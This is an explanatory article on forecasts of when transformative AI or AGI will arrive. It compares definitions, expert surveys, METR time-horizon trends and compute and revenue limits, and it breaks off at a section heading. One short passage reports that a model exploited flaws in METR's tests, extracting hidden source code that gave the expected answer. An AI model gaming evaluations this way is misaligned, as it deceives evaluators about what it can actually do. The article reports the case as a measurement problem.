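# How long until transformative AI: competing forecasts, and what past technological revolutions can tell us

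## What is being forecast, and what a reference class is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the term this meaning in 2016. Forecasting when such AI might arrive has since become a small field, whose members call a forecast of the date a timeline. A timeline is usually a set of probabilities spread over many years, and published timelines differ widely. Some forecasters expect AI to take over the work of AI researchers in 2027, while others put the chance that AI will be able to match people at most work by 2050 below 50%.

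That difference arises partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and partly because they are predicting the dates of different events. Even two people who mean the same event may reason from different stretches of history, one from the spread of electricity and the other from the last few years of AI research.

### The milestones

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is hard to check. Modellers often swap it for something countable, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of the review's text and the human authors checked it.)

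The more common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive work. Forecasters define it very differently. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. Scott Alexander's blog post *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) requires AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

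A stricter and more exact bar appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly polls AI scientists, economists and other specialists, along with "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. For this panel, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

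- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

A footnote on the same page gives a different definition, in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That wording has no cost limit and compares AI with the best people instead of the top tenth, which may be why accounts of the panel's definition vary. The two-part definition is the one the institute presents with its results.

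Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, needs criteria that a referee can apply, so it uses lists of tests. Its easier question is about a "weakly general" system. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a single system must do things that a typical college graduate finds easy, including solving the mathematics part of an American university entrance test from a picture and getting through all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The tests for the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, include a two-hour conversation with human judges who are told to ask difficult questions and try to catch the machine out.

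The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses narrower milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole research job, not only the coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone roughly where a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work.

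Defining a milestone by what a company would prefer avoids disputes over which test counts, but no company ever faces the choice in that form, so outsiders will have to infer the date from indirect signs. The project focuses on the superhuman researcher because of the research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. Top-expert-dominating AI would follow soon after if the loop is strong, but the two milestones could be years apart if it is weak.

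Some prominent forecasts define no milestone. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of predictions with just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that without a definition, nobody will be able to mark it right or wrong.

### The date a capability exists and the date it changes the economy

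Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Firms then put it into widely used products and ways of working. It begins to affect productivity or labour markets on a large scale only after that. Computer scientists mostly forecast when the capability will exist and economists mostly forecast when it will change the economy, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

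Alexander is unusual in putting numbers on both when AI will be able to do most knowledge work and how long it will then take to be widely used. He gives even odds that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. He calls the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives even odds that it lasts less than ten years. Adding the two medians gives roughly 2044, though medians of lopsided distributions do not strictly add. The same person can therefore forecast "2034" or "the mid-2040s", depending on whether the question is about what AI can do or what it is used for.

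People who worry about losing control of AI care about still other dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). One is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. It could in principle come before AI shows up in any economic statistic.

### Tasks and occupations: a gap of 69 years

Small changes in a question's wording can move the forecast date by decades. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, they asked when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, they asked when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

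The researchers put the date when machines can do every occupation 69 years after the date when they can do every task. It should be no later, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may well have been thinking of deployment, although they were instructed to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Perhaps the word "occupation" made them picture a particular job, such as nurse or judge, and the obstacles to replacing the people who do it, while "every task" brought nothing specific to mind. The gap was even wider in the 2022 survey, where the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Even under a single definition, changing how the question is asked can shift the answer by ten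 to fifteen years, so a survey date is of little use unless the question is quoted with it.

### Medians, spread and conditions

Most dates in circulation are medians. A median of 2034 means the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come by then as afterwards. It does not mean the forecaster expects it in 2034, and they may think any single year is unlikely.

The spread around the median matters as much as the median itself. Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so his probability takes seven years to rise from 25% to 50% and eleven to rise from 50% to 75%. This lopsided shape is common, because progress can stall in many ways and a cautious forecaster also leaves room for being wrong about something basic. It is also why forecasters quote medians rather than averages, since someone who gives a fair chance to "never" has no average date to report.

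Many forecasts are conditional as well: they hold only if something else happens. The LEAP result is easy to misread on this point. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The date of 2050 applies only if that happens, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 on the same footing. To get an outright probability one multiplies:

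- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The outright median therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between those points puts it at about 2057. These figures are approximate because they treat the panel's median answers to two questions as if one person had given both. But they show that "experts say 2050" overstates how soon the panel expects AGI.

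### Current forecasts

Company leaders also give dates, mostly in interviews and at conferences, and usually without defining what they are forecasting. The most specific date, reported in Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and concerns only software engineering. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects several others, but it is a weak source that misstates the 2023 survey's median as 2040, so its paraphrases deserve some caution.

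| Forecaster | Milestone | Median or nearest equivalent | Date of forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
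| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 | Later if laboratories or governments slow development |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI (list of tests) | September 2027 | July 2026 | None stated |
| Metaculus | "First general AI" (harder tests) | November 2030 | July 2026 | None stated |
| Scott Alexander (Astral Codex Ten) | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 2026 | None stated |
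| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, two-part definition | 2050 | April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, two-part definition | 2047 | April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (Observer) | AI handles most software engineering end to end | Within 6 to 12 months | January 2026 | None stated |
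| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI (TechBullion) | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | Within 12 to 18 months | February 2026 | None stated |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (TechBullion) | AGI, no definition reported | About 50% by 2030 | Early 2026 | None stated |
| Elon Musk, xAI (TechBullion) | AGI, no definition reported | By the end of 2026 | January 2026 | xAI's infrastructure grows as planned |

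Another copy of the same list, also from July 2026, gives the Metaculus dates as August 2028 and October 2032, so either pair could be off by a year or two.

In the table, the early dates tend to go with narrow or vague milestones and the late ones with the strictest definition. Differing definitions explain part of the twenty-year gap between Metaculus and LEAP, since a system could pass a fixed list of tests long before it beat strong professionals in every desk occupation at a tolerable price. Sarma and colleagues note that platforms like Metaculus must narrow the target to something checkable, which probably makes their dates earlier. But forecasters also disagree about what will happen. Alexander's definition is also broad, yet he gives a 75% chance by 2045, while the LEAP experts' figures imply less than 40% by then.

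When a forecast was made matters too. At the turn of 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as expecting things to happen "around 2030". By April his median for an automated coder was mid-2028. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the project's timelines had barely moved, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later the whole team thought 2027 likely, mainly because of a METR report about the pace of work inside Anthropic. The LEAP panel answered in the spring, before any of that evidence existed, so its members might give different dates now.

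### The assumption of no slowdown

The AI Futures Project's dates depend on a large assumption, that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. In the same article, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause. Their advice is consistent with their forecast, but anyone who wants to know what will actually happen would also need to account for the chance of a slowdown.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. The same view of the technology therefore gives a forecast above 50% if we assume no slowdown, and below 50% if we account for the chance of one.

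Laboratories paused some training in 2026, which makes the condition harder to interpret. "Substantial" has no agreed threshold, and a pause of a few weeks at one company may not count. If 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, people could disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met.

### Inside view, outside view and the reference class

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people planning a project focus on its details and give little thought to how similar projects turned out, which makes their plans too optimistic. Kahneman later called forecasting from the details of the case the inside view, and forecasting from the record of comparable cases the outside view. The set of comparable cases is the reference class. The base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred within that class.

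A homeowner who wants an extension adds up the prices of the bricks, labour and windows and gets $60,000, which is the inside view of the cost. She then finds 40 extensions of the same size in her town, which cost $84,000 on average. Thirty of them went over budget, so the base rate of overruns is 75%. The outside view of her own bill is the average, $84,000.

Kahneman and Tversky did not tell people to throw the inside view away. Their procedure was to choose a reference class, find the distribution of outcomes in it, make an intuitive estimate of the case in hand, judge how well such estimates have predicted results in the past, and then pull the estimate towards the class average accordingly:

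forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r ranges from 0, if such estimates have been worthless, to 1, if they have been reliable. If r is 0.25, the homeowner should expect to pay $84,000 + 0.25 × ($60,000 − $84,000) = $78,000.

Choosing the class is the awkward step, and there is no formula for it. Suppose six of the 40 extensions were on houses more than a century old, as hers is, and that those six cost $110,000 on average. The smaller class resembles her case more closely, but six is a small sample, and one disastrous project could account for the difference in average cost.

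With AI both difficulties are worse. Nobody has built AGI before, so every reference class is an analogy, and Sarma and colleagues think the lack of precedent limits the value of historical analogies. It also makes the estimate of r less reliable, because no forecast of AGI has yet proved correct, so there is no record to show how far to trust a detailed model of AI progress. Forecasters still have to choose a class. Some use the spread of electricity and computers, and others use the rate at which past inventions arrived, the long record of economic growth, or the recent trend in AI systems themselves. The AI trend is a borderline case because it is a record of past outcomes, but a short one that comes from the same field it is meant to predict.

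These classes also bear on different events. The history of electrification is evidence about how long factories take to reorganise around a new technology, but tells us almost nothing about when AI will be able to do a scientist's job. Alexander uses a class that fits his question when he estimates the diffusion gap. He starts from the personal computer, which he estimates took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He then shortens the figure because AI has so far spread faster than the PC did at the same stage.

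## The case for AGI within about five years

Forecasters who expect AGI by about 2031 mostly use AI's own recent past as their reference class. They argue that AI systems have improved along steep, measurable trends, and that companies can keep increasing the inputs behind those trends until around 2030. If the trends last that long, they expect AI to be able to carry out research projects that take people months or years.

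Some forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project with its forecast for 2027, now think five years is too long. But even in AI safety circles, most people expect extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, made this argument most fully in "The case for AGI by 2030", published in March 2025. He revisited it in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

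### What drives the trends

Todd put recent progress down to four things, each of which developers can do more of:

- Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. More computing power and more text make it better at this.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, usually with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to the right ones.
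- Test-time compute, which means letting the model reason for longer before it answers.
- Agent scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it tools and lets it act, look at the result and try again.

He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and Todd reported in October 2026 that so far they had.

Because progress has four drivers, it can continue when one of them stalls. This may already have happened at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company's published figures for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and has since made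 a large leap. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the pattern in the figures is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text.

Reinforcement learning may have less room left to scale up. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training a model, including $1 million on reinforcement learning. Doing ten times as much reinforcement learning would add only $9 million, or 9%, to the total. If reinforcement learning already made up half of the $100 million, a tenfold increase would add $450 million. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

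Todd's 2025 article argued that the inputs to AI progress cannot keep growing at their current pace much beyond 2030, so AI will either reach AGI by about then or start to improve much more slowly. According to *METR Time Horizons*, some people inside AI companies have held a similar view, in which the probability of AGI peaks once during the rapid build-up of chips and again many years later. If the early 2030s pass without AGI, anyone who reasons this way should move their median forecast later by much more than a year.

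Todd also estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that something like AGI would probably arrive in three to four years if the trends simply continued, and could arrive in one to two if progress accelerated.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The case depends most on METR's time horizon because it measures AI in hours of human work, the same unit people use to describe jobs and projects. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

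METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to finish as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

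Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. When p is 80%, the left-hand side is 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is 1.39/b doublings shorter than the 50% one.

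The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The gap is 3.4 doublings, so b is about 0.4, and each doubling of a task's length cut the odds of success by about a third. On this curve, the model would have had roughly a 40% chance of completing a ten-hour task and a 22% chance of completing a forty-hour one. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which shouldn't be taken literally. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

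A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI system can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Even among tasks close to an agent's 50% horizon, its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

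METR also requires a long task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. METR compares the AI with a capable newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, who will be slower than someone who knows it well.

### From seven months a doubling to under four

METR published its first results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The best models of the time succeeded almost always on tasks that take people less than four minutes, and rarely on tasks that take more than about four hours. The 50% horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR added that it was unclear how these results corresponded to real-world impact, since the same models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill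 computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

Even then METR suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones to measure newer models. It released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. Using the new results, *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the horizon was doubling every three to four months, or growing about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold a year at the old pace.

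METR revised the measurement again on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version, which adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that on this version recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

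A rough check gives the same pace. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. That is 3.3 doublings in 21 months, or one every 6.3 months. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is counted as 40 hours, the horizon grew sixtyfold between o1 and Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is 5.9 doublings in the next 21 months, or one every 3.6 months.

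### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second trend is in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark tells us little once the best models score close to 100% on it, and new models often skip the old tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with this by combining many benchmarks (37, when Todd described it in 2026) into one scale. A statistical model gives every AI system an ability and every benchmark a difficulty and a steepness:

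expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

The method can compare two systems that never took the same test, because the sets of tests taken by different systems overlap. The size of a point is arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) has since introduced a version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

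The best score on Epoch's index rose about twice as fast after early 2024 as before. Epoch puts growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already do 46% of short research tasks on their own"). GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra's score is a gain of 16 points over GPT-5 in 13 months. Progress among publicly released models has been fast and fairly steady since 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a further speed-up, but it included models that Anthropic had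 not released.

The ECI provides a second measure of how fast AI is improving, but it cannot give a date for AGI because no score on it corresponds to AGI. It is also not fully independent of the first measure, since both weight coding and mathematics heavily. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three metrics concentrated in those two fields, where programs can easily check answers and companies have focused their reinforcement learning. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, although that benchmark had too little early data to be sure.

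### A worked extrapolation

To turn the time horizon into a date, a forecaster needs a starting value, a doubling time and a target:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting value)

Two natural targets are 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and 2,000 hours, about a year. From a starting value of 40 hours in September 2026, a 160-hour task is two doublings away, or 7.2 months at 3.6 months per doubling, which gives April 2027. A 2,000-hour task is 5.6 doublings away, which gives May 2028.

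The table repeats the calculation for three starting values and two doubling times. The March 2026 value, METR's measurement for Claude Mythos Preview, is a lower bound because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. The last starting value uses the stricter 80% standard. According to Todd, the best model reached three hours by that standard in April 2026.

| Starting value | Doubling time | 160-hour task | 2,000-hour task |
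|---|---|---|---|
| At least 16 hours, March 2026 (50% success) | 3.6 months | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| At least 16 hours, March 2026 (50% success) | 7 months | February 2028 | April 2030 |
| About 40 hours, September 2026 (50% success) | 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| About 40 hours, September 2026 (50% success) | 7 months | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| 3 hours, April 2026 (80% success) | 3.6 months | January 2028 | February 2029 |
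| 3 hours, April 2026 (80% success) | 7 months | August 2029 | October 2031 |

All twelve dates fall within about five years of late 2026, so people who accept the method tend to be confident in the conclusion. It doesn't depend on the fast trend lasting, since even at the old pace and with the stricter standard, AI would be able to do year-long tasks in 2031.

The base rate in this calculation is the doubling time, which depends on which models the forecaster includes. It is about seven months for models released since 2019 and about half that for models released since 2024. This choice shifts the forecast date for AI completing a year-long task by one and a half to three years. The choice between the two 50% starting values shifts it by a few months at most.

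Progress could also be faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times would never add up to more than 36 months, so the horizon would reach year-long tasks in early 2028 and become infinite in September 2029. Todd reports that many people expect something like this, because an AI system that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader replied that junior software developers can learn to finish multi-week tasks without being ready to lead a project that lasts years. METR fitted different curves to data on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

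### A short and noisy series

The fast trend is less than three years old. To reach year-long tasks, the forecast assumes nearly six more doublings, about as many as there were between o1 and GPT-6 Astra.

The individual measurements are also rough. Timothy Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress. METR's David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

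Mythos Preview is an example of the problem. Todd used its score on another index to estimate that its true horizon was around 40 hours, although METR's longest task at the time took 30 hours. If he was right, the best measured horizon hardly grew between March and September 2026. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

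Noise in the measured horizon matters little to forecasts based on the trend, because an error in the starting value shifts the dates only slightly when growth is exponential. If the true horizon is a third of the measured one, the dates slip by 1.6 doubling times, or about six months at the fast pace.

They can also point out that the trend has continued when people expected it to slow. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, the pace of 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. The newest figure is about twice that. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow largely because he set them halfway between the old trend and the new one. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not appeared in the figures by November 2026 but could still appear by the end of 2027.

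This record is decent evidence that the fast trend was real, but weaker evidence that it will last until 2028, because forecasters usually cannot foresee a break in a trend.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to drawing these lines at all, arguing in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale with equal units, as temperature has in degrees Celsius. Going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks might take a much smaller improvement in ability than going from month-long tasks to year-long ones, or a much larger one. The extrapolation only needs the number of hours to keep doubling, which doesn't strictly require equal units. But if nobody knows how much harder each doubling is, the main reason to expect six more doublings is that the last six happened.

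### The choice of target

Forecasters pick a task length for AGI, such as 160 or 2,000 hours, that seems to match the work they care about. METR's data doesn't show that AGI begins at either length, and forecasters could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

They reply that, because growth is exponential, even a large error in the target again makes only a small difference to the date. A target ten times longer is 3.3 doublings further away, which adds a year at the fast pace and just under two years at the old one. Someone who thinks AGI requires 20,000-hour tasks, about ten years of one person's work, would still get a date in 2029 from the newest figures.

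This argument assumes that METR's tasks differ from a researcher's job only in length. If the missing ability is something else, such as judging which questions are worth pursuing, the time horizon could grow to any length and AI still couldn't do the job. In an early test of this in November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of the ECI did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

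Horizons also look shorter inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own in October, but METR's newest figure implies that they should complete well over half. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is growing. People who expect AGI soon can answer that the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, so AI is improving quickly on real work too, from a lower starting point.

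### Computing power, electricity and money

Even a real trend stops if companies run out of the inputs it depends on. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the computing power used in training has grown three to four times a year. Todd estimates that the price of computing usually falls by around 30% a year. Together, these figures imply that the largest training runs cost 2.1 to 2.8 times as much each year as the year before. If such a run cost $5 billion in 2026 (an invented figure), it would cost $100–300 billion in 2030 and $1–7 trillion in 2033. Only a few companies could pay the 2030 price, and the top of the 2033 range is several per cent of annual world output.

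Computing prices may not fall at their usual rate. Todd found that they rose by 30% over four months in early 2026, the first sharp increase on record.

Todd replies that AI companies' sales have been growing faster than these costs. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue running at $100 billion a year. Todd also thinks the higher price of computing may partly reflect demand. A chip that rents for about $2 an hour can do the work of roughly ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. If those workers became as good as office staff, customers would pay far more for the chip, and that money would pay for more data centres. But he warns that Anthropic has driven the recent growth partly by catching up with OpenAI, which it cannot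 keep doing.

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI compared four possible limits: power, chip production, data, and delays in moving data between chips. They found power the tightest, but still thought a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030, partly because companies can spread one run over several sites. Todd's 2025 article estimated that AI chips would be using about 4% of American electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase would bring that to 40%, which would require building many power stations.

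These limits matter much more at the old pace than at the new one. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, AI will reach year-long tasks in 2028 or early 2029, before spending or power becomes prohibitive. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, it will reach them between late 2029 and late 2031, just as the limits begin to constrain progress. The claim that the old pace would be enough is therefore weaker than it appears from the table.

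The other reply is that AI progress may depend less on computing power than it used to. *METR Time Horizons* points out that horizons grew much faster in 2024 and 2025, although spending on computing did not grow faster. It estimates that companies gained about two extra years of progress at little extra cost by finding a better way to use the computing power they had. METR similarly concluded that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speedup in progress at Anthropic.

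It is doubtful that better methods alone could sustain the trend. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, and some methods may work, or be discovered, only at a larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the recent speed-up rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, because the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without hitting them. He still finds it plausible that they will appear later.

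METR looked for limits of this kind while working inside Anthropic. It saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"). But METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and has no confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. At the fast pace, AI would reach month-long tasks within those 12 months, but not year-long ones.

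## The case for fifteen to twenty years or more

Forecasters who expect AGI in the late 2030s or the 2040s mostly accept that AI has improved quickly. They doubt that test scores show how far AI is from doing whole jobs, and they expect growth to slow before AI can do them.

The fullest statement of this view is *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, forecast when remote work, meaning all the work that people can do from home, would be fully automated. He gave this roughly a 30% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by about 2045. Despite these long timelines, he finds it quite plausible that automation will eventually make the world economy grow explosively, and Fortune reported in 2025 that he was joining Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.

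Twenty years is a long timeline only by recent standards. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner on how the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected AGI in ten to twenty years, while people with long ones saw no sign that it would arrive within thirty.

### Revenue instead of benchmarks

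Erdil argues that no benchmark score corresponds to automating remote work, so the forecaster has to guess the target. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes a similar complaint even about GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that hundreds of experts helped to build from realistic job tasks. Extrapolating other trends gives absurdly late dates. The trend in the share of American income that goes to workers, for example, gives a century or more.

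Erdil preferred revenue because it has a natural finishing line. If AI did all remote work at the price employers pay now, its revenue would equal the wages of remote workers. He estimated those wages in three steps:

- Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of American wages. That makes $7.4 trillion a year.
- The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion.
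- Most other countries have fewer such jobs, which brings the figure down to about $20 trillion.

He used Nvidia's sales as the figure for current revenue. The company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to both AI companies and large technology firms. It sold about $100 billion of AI chips in 2024. The target is 200 times that, or 7.6 doublings, so revenue would reach it in seven or eight years if it doubled every year.

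Erdil didn't expect revenue to keep doubling every year. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had grown linearly rather than exponentially, by about $20 billion each quarter. He also pointed to the internet industry, whose revenue doubled about once a year from 1990 to 2000, rising from under $1 billion to $800 billion. By his count, it has doubled at most twice more since then, after inflation.

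His reference class here contains only the internet boom, which shows that growth this fast can stop suddenly. One case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

### How much a slowdown moves the date

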